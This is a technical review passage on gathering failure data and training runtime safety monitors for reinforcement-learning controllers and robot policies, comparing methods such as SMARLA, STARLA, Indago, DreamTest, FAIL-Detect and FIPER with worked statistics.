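| Study | Task | Training episodes | Episodes kept for the predictor |
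|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Humanoid | About 275,000 | Last 200,000 (73%) |
| Vardhan and Sztipanovits | Braking, uniform road | 5,000 | Last 300 (6%) |
| Vardhan and Sztipanovits | Braking, road with a patch of different friction | 15,000 | Last 5,000 (33%) |
| Biagiola and Tonella | Parking | 8,789 | Last 50% |
| Biagiola and Tonella | Humanoid | 6,965 | Last 90% |
| Biagiola and Tonella | Driving | 11,274 | Last 70% |

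Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a controller to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. On a road with uniform friction, random testing took 10,738 episodes on average to find a failure, while testing with a predictor of the kind Uesato and colleagues used took 6. When the road had a patch of different friction, the averages were 22,252 and 36.

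They also fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the starting conditions of the recorded failures and drew new tests from it. This took 4 episodes on the road with the patch but 3,991 on the uniform road. Vardhan and Sztipanovits say the mixture does badly when the recorded failures lie far from the finished controller's failures. The predictor used the same 300 episodes and did well, possibly because it also learned from the safe ones. SMARLA's classifier also learns from both safe and unsafe episodes, so it may have some of the same protection.

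Vardhan and Sztipanovits report that the predictor's performance depended heavily on how the controller's training had gone. They attribute this to controllers that did not improve steadily. They tried to make learning smoother by limiting the size of each policy update, but this had little effect.

Uesato and colleagues ran each of their 50 humanoid versions for 160,000 episodes and also found that the failure rate went up and down across versions. The last version was not especially reliable. They suggest that training no longer did much to reduce falls because falls had become so rare. For their humanoid searches, they therefore tested the most reliable version of each agent that they could identify.

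A policy from shortly before the end of training can fail more often than an earlier one. Developers should therefore choose late-training episodes by how closely the policy that produced them behaves like the final one, as well as by date.

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, trains a classifier on starting configurations and outcomes from the training log, then searches for configurations with a high predicted risk of failure. To choose their cut-offs, they tried discarding between 5% and 80% of the log and kept the classifier with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%.

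| Task | Share discarded | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | First 50% | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | First 10% | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | First 30% | 25% | 12% |

These scores do not show which cut-off is best for the finished controller, because most failures in the test set came from older versions. The test set was a random sample of the same log with only the first 5% removed. The search results are better evidence. The most productive version of Indago found 27 failures per 100 configurations in Parking, 4 in Humanoid and 42 in Driving, compared with about 1 for random testing in each. Starting the search from old failures was significantly better than starting from random configurations in 21 of 60 comparisons and never significantly worse.

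Sometimes late training contains too few failures even for this. When Biagiola and Tonella trained controllers on easier versions of the tasks, only 17 failures remained in Parking and 13 in Driving after filtering. They then trained a model to predict a continuous score, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road, instead of a yes or no. Search with this model found 3, 12 and 10 failures per 100 configurations in the three tasks, while replaying old failures found 1, 1 and 2. A monitor could likewise learn to predict the smallest gap to the car ahead. Every episode would then supply an example, including safe ones that came close to a crash.

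### Stale labels

A training log records what the controller did at the time, so a recorded failure is a stale label if the final policy handles the same starting configuration safely. Xu and colleagues, who learn from such logs to search for new failures, measured how often this happens by re-running thousands of recorded configurations with the final controller. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts and rates.

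| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Outcomes that changed | 91 (2.0%) | 845 (7.9%) | 518 (10.0%) |
| From failure to pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| From pass to failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate when re-run | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Recorded failures that passed when re-run | About 60% | About 59% | About 38% |
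| Failures when re-run that the log records as passes | About 30% | About 57% | About 44% |

At least 90% of the labels were unchanged in every task. Most configurations pass both times, however, so this percentage can be high even when many failure labels change. In Parking, only about 40% of the failure labels were unchanged, compared with 98% of all labels.

Some outcomes would change even if the controller stayed the same, because an episode can depend on chance. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once and warn that such labels are noisy. The two directions of change help to separate chance from real differences. If the controller had not changed, a configuration would be as likely to fail first and pass second as the other way round, so the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired outcomes, compares them using

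$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The result is 28.6 for Parking, where the final controller was clearly better than the versions in the log, and 7.9 for DonkeyCar, where the final controller was worse. For Humanoid it is only 1.3, so chance could explain the difference between the two counts. But a controller that lost old weaknesses and gained new ones at the same rate would produce the same result. Running each configuration several times would help distinguish these explanations. Biagiola and Tonella ran each configuration ten times in their two non-deterministic simulators, and counted it as a failure if more than half of its runs failed.

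Stale labels reduced the predictors' performance surprisingly little. Xu and colleagues trained their own model on the old labels and tested it on both old and new ones. Its ROC area fell from 0.832 on the old labels to 0.817 on the new ones in Parking, from 0.806 to 0.802 in Humanoid, and from 0.830 to 0.829 in DonkeyCar. A model can therefore learn a useful ranking from old outcomes even if many of the failure labels no longer apply.

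Re-running old failures is also a good way to find new ones in these tasks. About 40% of the recorded parking failures failed again, nearly 30 times the failure rate for all re-run configurations. The ratio is about 6 for Humanoid and 5 for DonkeyCar. However, a developer who re-ran only the old failures would miss every configuration that had changed from pass to failure.

### Preparing late-training episodes for a monitor

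For a monitor like SMARLA, a crash from late training is still a real crash, but the states that preceded it may not lead to a crash under the final policy. Developers can reduce this problem with some preparation.

Evaluators first need checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. They can compare a checkpoint with the final policy by measuring how often both choose the same action in the same state. The agreement has to be very high. If two policies have a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, they make identical choices throughout a 29-step highway episode about 75% of the time. Over the roughly 146 steps of an unsafe Cart-Pole episode, this drops to 23%.

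Developers aren't limited to the episodes in the log, because they can run a promising checkpoint in simulation for as long as they like. Each new episode takes as much computation as one with the final policy but is more likely to be unsafe. If the final policy fails once in 110,000 episodes and the checkpoint once in 1,000, the checkpoint produces 110 times as many failures in the same number of episodes.

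These runs should have exploration switched off. During training, a Q-learning controller typically takes a random action in a small share of steps. If that share is 5%, about 77% of 29-step episodes contain at least one random action, and some crashes will result from that action rather than the policy. Uesato and colleagues found that their driving agent failed about half as often when it always took its preferred action as when it sampled actions from its own probabilities. When they replayed old humanoid failures, starting with those from the least noisy versions also worked slightly better than ignoring the noise.

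Developers next re-run the starting conditions of all the unsafe episodes with the final policy. Those that end in a violation again are true failures of the final policy, and the new recordings can replace the old ones. For the rest, developers can load a state from a few steps before the old violation and run the final policy from there. If a violation still occurs, the state is dangerous for the final policy as well, though that policy might never have reached it by itself. If the policy recovers, training on the old episode would lead the monitor to raise false alarms, so developers should drop the episode or give it a low weight.

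SMARLA also needs new Q-values for any old episode it keeps, because an older network may put the same state in a different group. In the invented example from the first section, with buckets of width 0.2, Q-values of 3.05 and 2.71 gave bucket numbers 16 and 14. If the older network gave 2.75 and 2.35 for that state, the bucket numbers would be 14 and 12. The classifier would then learn about a group that the final controller may never visit. Passing the recorded states through the final network gives the new Q-values without another simulation, provided the log contains every state, not just the starting condition and outcome.

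Before combining the data, developers should compare the types of failure in late training with those of the final policy. Suppose a late-training set contains 90 crashes into a slower car ahead and 10 during lane changes, while the final policy's crashes are 30% of the first type and 70% of the second. If a monitor catches 95% of the first type and 30% of the second, its recall is 88.5% on the late-training crashes but 49.5% on the final policy's. Correcting for the base rate would not close this gap, because the mix of crash types differs.

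Biagiola and Tonella found some evidence that failures from training can miss some of the ways a finished controller fails. They ran the finished controllers on the configurations that had caused failures during training, and compared the resulting failures with those that Indago found. In Humanoid, Indago's failures covered more kinds of behaviour. In Parking and Driving, both sets covered the same kinds but in different proportions.

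A small sample of the final policy's failures may not reveal such a change. If a type makes up a fifth of the final policy's failures, a random sample of ten will include none of that type about 11% of the time.

The test set must still come only from the final policy, run under operating conditions, and should exclude any starting conditions that developers re-ran for the training set. A high score on late-training failures would show only that the monitor can predict the failures of earlier versions of the controller, which nobody plans to use.

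### Access to the training records

All of this requires more access than SMARLA was meant to need. A monitor trained on late-training episodes would be grey-box instead of black-box, even if it observed the same things in operation. Running checkpoints also requires access to the saved networks.

The supplier could prepare the data and hand over only the rows of abstract states and labels. This would keep the network private, but the safety engineers would have to trust the supplier's choice of checkpoints and its checks for stale labels. They could still test the monitor by running the final controller themselves. The supplier also has to plan ahead, because checkpoints and full episode records are available only if someone saved them during training.

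### Quantity against relevance

Going further back in training yields more unsafe episodes, but they resemble the final policy's failures less. A simple calculation shows when the extra episodes help. Suppose a developer has n_f crashes from the final policy and n_l from late training, and wants to estimate the final policy's average for some measurement, such as speed ten steps before a crash. The measurement has standard deviation σ in both groups, but its average differs between them by δ.

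With only the final-policy crashes, the expected squared error is σ²/n_f. Combining the groups reduces the random error but introduces a bias:

$$\text{squared error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_f+n_l} + \left(\frac{n_l}{n_f+n_l}\right)^2\delta^2$$

Setting this below σ²/n_f and simplifying gives the condition for the combined data to be better:

$$|\delta| < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_f}+\frac{1}{n_l}}$$

Combining 20 final-policy crashes with 200 late-training ones helps if the two groups' averages differ by less than 0.23σ. This limit shrinks as the number of final-policy crashes grows, falling to 0.10σ with 222 of them.

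The right-hand side is also the standard error of the measured difference between the two groups. A difference just large enough to do harm is therefore about as large as the random error in measuring it, so developers usually can't tell from a comparison of averages whether the late-training crashes are similar enough. A safer approach is to try several weights for these crashes, including zero, and choose the one that works best on final-policy episodes set aside for that purpose. Developers can also give the classifier the training stage as an extra input, as Uesato and colleagues did, and set it to its final value in operation.

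Researchers could test the proposal directly on the highway task by training three monitors with the same safe episodes but different collisions. The first would get 20 of the 222 final-policy collisions, the second would get the same 20 plus 200 from late checkpoints, and the third would get all 222. Researchers would then compare the monitors' recall on a large new set of final-policy episodes at the same false-alarm rate. The difference between the first two would show how much the late-training collisions help, and the difference between the second and third would show how much less useful they are than final-policy collisions.

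## Producing unsafe episodes by search and simulation

Developers can search for failures of the final policy by running it in a simulator under deliberately difficult conditions. They can vary the starting position, the traffic or a disturbance during the run, such as a gust of wind. Late-training failures, by contrast, come from weaker versions of the controller.

The search needs a score for how close each run came to a violation, because a pass alone doesn't show which runs to build on. For the highway car, the score could be the smallest gap to another vehicle. Suppose 100 random runs produce no collision, but in one of them the gap shrinks to 2 metres. The search makes small changes to that run's starting conditions, for example by slowing the car ahead, and runs the controller again. If a variant brings the gap down to 1 metre, the next round starts from that variant. A genetic algorithm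 does this with a population of runs and also combines parts of different runs.

The final policy produced the failures found this way, so their labels aren't stale. But a search mostly turns up the failures that are easiest to find, so the mix of failures can be very different from the mix in service.

### STARLA's evolutionary search

Before SMARLA, the same research group built a search tool called STARLA. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) applied it to controllers for Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car.

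STARLA starts with 1,500 random episodes and searches for episodes with low reward, a high predicted risk of a violation and low certainty. Like SMARLA, it estimates risk with a random forest that uses the abstract states an episode visited. Certainty is the average gap between the probabilities of the chosen action and the next most likely one. When the gap is small, a slight change can make the controller choose a different action.

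STARLA combines two episodes without simulation by finding an abstract state that both visited and joining the start of one to the end of the other. The controller has similar Q-values at the join, so the new episode is plausible, though it may be impossible in practice. STARLA also occasionally mutates an episode, for example by slightly shifting the cart's position or the pole's angle, and runs the controller from the altered state. After at most ten generations, it runs the most promising episodes in the simulator and keeps those that end in a violation.

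The table compares STARLA with random testing for the same number of simulated episodes. The gains are calculated from the average counts.

| Task | Episodes run | Violations, STARLA | Violations, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole, including the initial 1,500 | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain-Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain-Car, including the initial 1,500 | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

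These controllers failed in about 33% and 13% of random episodes, which left little room for a search to do better. If a third of random episodes fail, a search can find at most three times as many failures in the same number of runs. The possible improvement is larger when failures are rare, but the search's initial episodes may then contain too few violations to train the random forest.

STARLA can also create violations that depend on unrealistic conditions. If the controller departs from the planned actions while STARLA runs a joined episode, STARLA gives it the planned state instead of the simulator's actual state. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare this to sensor noise and report that 94% of the Cart-Pole states where this happened had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the planned state. But cosine distance ignores size, so it would be zero even if every number describing the cart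 doubled, including its position and speed. Some violations may therefore depend on sensor errors that would never occur, and a monitor trained on them could raise alarms in situations the controller handles well.

### Imagining an episode before running it

A realistic simulator can take minutes per episode, so a search through thousands of candidates needs a faster way to score them. Xu and colleagues' DreamTest scores them with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will develop step by step. It learns this model from the controller's training log. Unlike Indago, which uses only the starting configuration, DreamTest predicts the whole episode, including the controller's actions.

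At each imagined step t, the model estimates the probability d_t that the episode ends there and the probability y_t that this ending is a failure. The failure score is

$$s = \sum_t \left[\prod_{i<t}(1-d_i)\right] d_t\, y_t$$

where the product is the probability that the episode is still running. As an invented example, suppose a car has a 20% chance of ending its run at a tight bend, where 90% of endings are failures. Otherwise it reaches the end of the track, where 5% are. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.22. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes.

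Xu and colleagues compared it with five predictors that use only the starting configuration. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, computed from the final controller's outcomes.

| Task | Share of failures | DreamTest | Best other predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.120 | 0.061 | 97% |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.198 | 0.177 | 12% |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 0.422 | 0.304 | 39% |

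The Humanoid gain was not statistically significant. In Parking the area nearly doubled to 0.12, but at that value most configurations flagged as risky would still pass.

Imagining the episode helped most when the outcome depended on a long series of actions. When Xu and colleagues had the model predict without imagining, its area on the original log labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar but only from 0.210 to 0.205 in Humanoid. They suggest the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

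They then used each method to choose 50 configurations to run in the simulator and counted the failures that were not already in the log. The following averages are over ten runs, using the best search algorithm for each predictor and ten copies of the predictor combined.

| Task | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best other predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
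| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

Random testing found fewer than one new failure per run in Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four in Humanoid. In Humanoid, the difference between DreamTest and the best other predictor could again be due to chance.

The search algorithm also matters. In DonkeyCar, DreamTest did best by ranking 3,000 fresh configurations and running the riskiest 50. With a genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures, it produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 were exact repeats of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate enough to keep the search in one dense region of failures. Counting all 36.8 as new training examples would greatly overestimate the new information gained.

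The world model makes mistakes, such as letting an imagined car drive past the point where the real one crashes. These mistakes can make DreamTest miss failures, but they don't create false failures, because the simulator checks every configuration DreamTest proposes. Training a monitor directly on imagined episodes would remove this check.

### Kinds of failure matter more than counts

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) modified Indago to look for variety as well as failures. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, favours configurations that are likely to fail and that differ from those it has already selected. They counted kinds of failure much as Xu and colleagues did, by grouping failing runs that unfolded in similar ways.

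In Parking, Indago found a median of 14.5 failures and 5 kinds of failure per run, while Indago-Nexus found a median of 10 failures and 7 kinds. In the driving task, the median number of kinds rose from 3 with Indago to 5.5 with Indago-Nexus. In Humanoid, both tools typically found only one kind.

Indago-Nexus's smaller Parking set is better for a monitor if failures of the same kind are similar enough. If they are identical, Indago-Nexus provides 7 useful examples and Indago provides 5, but if they are unrelated, Indago-Nexus provides 10 and Indago provides 14.5. By the formula for the effective number of examples, the two sets are equally useful at a similarity of about 0.35, assuming that each set's failures are evenly divided among its kinds.

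Finding more failures can add little variety. In the driving task, one version of Indago-Nexus always selected the configuration with the highest predicted risk and found a median of 50 failures of 6 kinds. Another version, which balanced risk against variety, found 30 failures of 5 kinds.

A search for variety also overrepresents rare kinds of failure. A kind that accounts for 90% of failures in service might make up only a seventh of a set with seven kinds. Developers can give that kind more weight in training if they have some idea of the real mix. They can't give more weight to a kind that the search never found, so variety is usually the better choice for training.

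### Perturbed and generated failures

Developers can also turn a successful run into a failure by interfering with it. For example, they can make a simulated robot arm reach slightly to the left of an object or open its gripper too early. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) describes several systems, including AHA and Guardian, that create failure data by altering a robot's actions in simulation.

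Failures that the developer causes in simulation are easy to produce, and the simulator records what happened. But because the developer causes them, the controller may give no sign that a failure is coming. If the developer opens the gripper at step 50, a monitor that uses Q-values, as SMARLA does, has nothing unusual to detect before then. Training it to raise an alarm at step 40 would teach it to treat ordinary behaviour as dangerous.

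*RoboCoEvo* (2026) starts from a failure that has already happened. An AI agent edits the positions of the robot and the objects in a simulator to create variants with the same kind of failure. The variants are meant to teach a robot to recover, and repeated practice on the same problem helps with that, but in a monitor's training set they would mostly repeat one example.

Santhosh and colleagues generate videos of failures instead of simulating them. They combine the robot's motion from a recorded failure with the opening scene of a successful run. A world model, which they adapted using recordings of successes and failures, then generates a video of what would happen next. They label each video by what it shows, because a motion that caused a drop in one scene may be harmless in another.

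In one industrial task, a two-armed robot picks up a reel, passes it between its arms and stacks it. For this task, 108 attempts at video generation produced 75 usable failure videos from only 23 recorded failures. Santhosh and colleagues trained one failure detector on 66 real episodes and another on the same episodes plus the 75 videos. They tested both on 74 real episodes from a separate recording session.

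| Training data | Failures detected | Average precision | Failure-free episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real episodes | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real episodes and generated videos | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

This is encouraging because a detector trained partly on artificial failures did better on real ones, but the test was small. Suppose the second detector caught everything the first did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same detector one time in 16. The training settings also mattered. Another detector trained only on real data, with a different share of failure examples and a shorter training run, caught 21 failures. The two real-data detectors differed by more than the gain from the generated videos.

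The test also doesn't measure early warning, because the detectors only had to recognise a failure while it was happening. Nearly half of the test episodes contained a failure, a far higher share than in routine operation.

Errors in the world model can affect the training data directly, since nobody checks the videos against a simulator or robot. Filtering removed about 10% of them as unusable, but a reviewer could easily miss a reel that slides slightly too far. In a second experiment, generated data raised a small model's recall from 82.5% to 96.7% for putting a can in a drawer. The same model's recall stayed at 53.3% for placing a vial and a test tube in a rack, which requires more precision.

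### Testing on ordinary failures

Developers who train a monitor on failures found by search need to know whether it will recognise those that occur in service. Zolfagharian and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained decision trees on equal numbers of violations from STARLA and safe episodes from random runs. Median precision and recall were both about 99% in Cart-Pole, and 96% and 93% respectively in Mountain-Car.

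These scores come from cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, so the test violations also came from the search. STARLA builds new episodes from parts of old ones, so near-copies could appear in both training and test data. The trees could also have learned to identify unsafe episodes by any trace the search leaves in them, because all the unsafe episodes came from the search and all the safe ones from random runs. Including safe episodes from the search would make this shortcut less useful.

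Neither the STARLA study nor *FailureGen* both trains a monitor on a controller's failures found by search and tests it on violations from that controller's ordinary operation. *FailureGen* tests on real failures, but its training failures are generated rather than found by search.

Researchers could run the missing experiment by training SMARLA on STARLA's violations and measuring its recall on violations from random runs of the same controller. This should be fairly easy, since both tools use Cart-Pole, Mountain-Car and the same kind of abstract states. Zolfagharian also presents them as complementary, with STARLA for testing before deployment and SMARLA for monitoring afterwards. Researchers would also need to compare false-alarm rates, because unrealistic training failures could make the monitor too cautious.

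### Learning from near misses

A search also produces many near misses, and developers can record how close each one came to a violation. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) trains monitors to predict this safety margin.

One of their systems uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a runway. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. If c_t is its distance from the centreline in metres at time t, the margin is

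$$y_t = |c_t| - 5$$

A margin of zero or more is a violation, −0.5 is a near miss and −5 means the aircraft is exactly on the line. A neural network forecasts the margin over the next few seconds from recent margins, the steering system's outputs and conditions such as cloud cover. The monitor predicts a violation if the highest forecast value reaches zero.

The network forecasts a range of possible margins. To learn the value that the margin should stay below with probability q, it minimises

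$$L_q = q\,\max(0,\, y-\hat{y}) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\, \hat{y}-y)$$

where ŷ is the forecast and y the actual margin. With q = 0.95, a forecast that is 1 metre too low costs 0.95, while one that is 1 metre too high costs only 0.05. The network therefore learns to forecast on the high side, which makes the monitor cautious. Safe runs contribute to this training at every time step.

For forecasts 3 seconds ahead, the best model's typical error was 1.2% of the margin's average size for distance from the centreline, but 38% for the aircraft's heading. In a car-driving task with only 175 short episodes, the lowest error was about 20%. Sharifi and colleagues did not test the method with scarce violations. Violations appeared in the test data of 52% of the runs for distance from the centreline, 22% for heading and 34% for driving. Biagiola and Tonella's search with a continuous score provides better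 evidence about scarce failures.

Margins can give a more precise estimate of the violation rate than a count of violations. Suppose an aircraft completes 100 runs without a violation. By the 3/p rule, this suggests only that the violation rate is below about 3%. If the worst margins from each run follow a bell curve with a mean of −2.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the estimated rate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.8%.

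The estimate depends heavily on the bell curve. A controller that always corrects its course 4 metres from the centreline would have many near misses and almost no violations, so the curve would overestimate its risk. The curve can also underestimate risk. In many of the runway simulations, the system followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. Runs in which it tracks the correct line contain little information about when it will choose the wrong one, even if they come close to the limit.

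## Monitors trained on safe episodes alone

The runway monitor learns from safe runs, but it needs a margin that developers can measure and forecast. Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, needs no such margin. An anomaly monitor learns what a controller's safe episodes look like and raises an alarm when a new episode departs from them. It treats unfamiliar states as warning signs, whereas SMARLA ignores them. The approach is attractive because safe episodes are plentiful, with 99,999 available from a controller that has one unsafe episode in 100,000.

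Much recent work of this kind concerns robots trained by imitation learning, where a neural network learns to copy human demonstrations of a task. The demonstrations usually succeed, so the training data is already a record of normal behaviour. These studies count task failures, such as a dropped hammer or a badly folded towel, whether or not anything unsafe happened.

### Setting the threshold from safe episodes

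Developers can set a threshold for an anomaly score without seeing a failure. According to *FailBench* (2026), for most monitors that work from a robot policy's own signals, they do this by applying conformal prediction to successful runs alone. This use of conformal prediction, called conformal calibration, relies only on the ranks of the scores, so it needs no assumption about their distribution.

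The developers run the controller for n safe episodes that they did not use to train the monitor, and record the highest score in each. To limit the false-alarm rate to α, they sort these scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so four of the 99 calibration scores lie above the threshold.

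The guarantee requires the new safe episode to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 episodes is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the probability that it exceeds the threshold by ranking 96 or higher is 5%. The rule needs at least 1/α − 1 safe episodes, or 19 for a 5% limit. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the guarantee holds only if the threshold is too high for any score to reach.

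Setting a monitor's alarm threshold on safe episodes can limit false alarms, but it does not limit missed failures. Suppose the monitor's score is a random number and the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The monitor then catches only about 5% of unsafe episodes. A monitor that tends to score unsafe episodes lower than safe ones catches even fewer. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, prove a false-alarm limit for their monitor, FIPER, and acknowledge that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

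### FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, a different group from the one behind DreamTest, compared several anomaly scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Their best score, logpZO, uses a neural network that learns to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. An observation O combines features of the camera images with the robot's own position. For a new observation, the network f gives

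$$Z = O + f(O), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert Z \rVert^2$$

A familiar observation should produce standard noise. The score is the squared length of that noise, which on average equals its number of dimensions. In one task an observation consists of 274 numbers, so a familiar one should score around 274. An unfamiliar observation tends to land further from the centre and score higher.

Scores rise and fall during a normal run, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes over time. It averages the scores of some successful runs at each time step, then uses other successful runs to set how far above that average a score can go before the monitor raises an alarm. The nominal false-alarm limit is 5%.

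The simulated tasks were putting a can in a bin (Can), placing a square nut on a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two robot arms (Transport) and assembling a frame (Toolhang). On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The table covers the four simulated tasks under normal conditions and two of the real-robot tests under altered conditions. The test counts are calculated from rounded success rates, so the counts for the simulated tasks may be off by a few.

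| Test | Successful runs used for the threshold | Successful test runs | Failed test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 989 | 980 | 20 |
| Square | 898 | 900 | 100 |
| Transport | 844 | 850 | 150 |
| Toolhang | 747 | 770 | 230 |
| Real robot, crumpled towel | 30 | 29 | 21 |
| Real robot, spill with a green towel | 17 | 26 | 24 |

Some robot tests had even fewer failures. One had only two failures in 20 runs, even though the test set included every failure the researchers recorded in that setting. With only two failures, detecting or missing one changes recall by 50 percentage points.

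Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures average the best score in each setting, so a developer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

One baseline, PCA-kmeans, measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations. The other, STAC, checks whether successive plans agree. In simulation, logpZO came first in at least 9 of 16 comparisons, STAC in 4 and PCA-kmeans in none. STAC took 1.45 seconds per time step because it samples 256 plans, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

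Half of these comparisons use a "weighted accuracy". This metric multiplies recall by the share of runs that succeeded, multiplies the share of successful runs without an alarm by the share of runs that failed, and adds the two results. Since 98% of the Can runs succeeded, a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would score 98%.

### FIPER and its two signals

FIPER raises an alarm only when both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the controller's choice of action is uncertain. Römer and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which should be small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones.

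The second score measures how widely the controller's possible plans spread out. Controllers of this kind can generate different plans from the same observation. FIPER samples a batch of them, divides the space of hand positions into cells, and computes the entropy at each step of the plan:

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the share of samples in cell c. If half the plans go left of an obstacle and half go right, all within one cell on each side, the entropy is only 1 bit. Samples spread evenly over 16 cells give 4 bits. The variance of the plans could be large in both cases, even though left and right may both be perfectly good choices.

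FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps, which prevents a single odd image from triggering an alarm. It used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. It used the same runs to train the observation score and to set the thresholds, although its proof requires separate sets of runs.

The simulated tasks are sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place. The real-world tasks are folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The run counts below are calculated from rounded success rates, and the other figures are balanced accuracies.

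| Task | Successful test runs | Failed test runs | logpZO | STAC | FIPER, plan score only | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 260 | 140 | 67% | 48% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking | 336 | 464 | 69% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing a T | 104 | 196 | 55% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Pretzel, real | 10 | 10 | 65% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Chair, real | 13 | 7 | 92% | 88% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | | | 69% | 68% | 74% | 78% |

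FIPER has the best average, but its four-point lead over the plan score alone comes almost entirely from the two real tasks, which had about 17 failures in total. In the simulated tasks, which had about 800 failures, FIPER and the plan score both average 70%.

Römer and colleagues also tested an alarm that needs only one of the two scores to exceed its threshold.

| Threshold | Both scores: recall | Both scores: false-alarm rate | Either score: recall | Either score: false-alarm rate |
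|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

Requiring both scores for an alarm prevents most false alarms but lowers recall somewhat. If each score alone has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, requiring both keeps the rate at or below 5%, while accepting either can bring it to 10%. Römer and colleagues prefer requiring both but suggest accepting either where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

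FIPER's main results use the threshold in the first row, which the proof does not cover. That threshold limits the chance of a false alarm at each step but not over the whole run. If each of 40 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of safe runs would have at least one.

Even the conformal thresholds exceeded their nominal limits, which ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%. A likely reason is that more than half of the successful test runs took place under altered conditions, so they were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Ten calibration runs are also too few for most of those limits, since they cannot support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%.

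*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the opposite rule to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its monitor raises an alarm if the model's internal features are far from those in its training data or if successive plans disagree. In a block task with one model, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.95 for disagreement, 0.73 for the features and 0.81 for the combination. In a drawer task with another model, it was 0.83 for disagreement, 0.90 for the features and 0.91 for the combination. The better signal depended on the task and model, and developers who have no recorded failures cannot tell in advance which to use.

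### Unsafe and unusual are different things

Anomaly monitors assume that unsafe episodes look unusual and safe ones do not. This assumption would fail if, for example, a robot carried a full mug smoothly to a shelf but set it down slightly too close to the edge. The camera images and plans would resemble those from hundreds of successful runs until the mug fell.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, separates erratic failures from task-progression failures, in which a robot consistently takes actions that do not solve the task. Checking whether plans agree can reveal erratic failures but can miss a robot that consistently follows a bad plan. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to check the robot's progress. Failures in software agents can also resemble normal behavior. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure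 Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that when an agent built on a language model omits a step, the rest of its run looks like ordinary text and tool use.

FAIL-Detect tested a real case of harmless novelty in its spill task by giving a green towel to a robot trained with white and grey ones. One version of the controller still cleaned up the spill in 38 of 50 runs. But when the threshold was set under normal conditions, most of the monitors did worse in the robot tests with altered conditions, and some flagged nearly every run.

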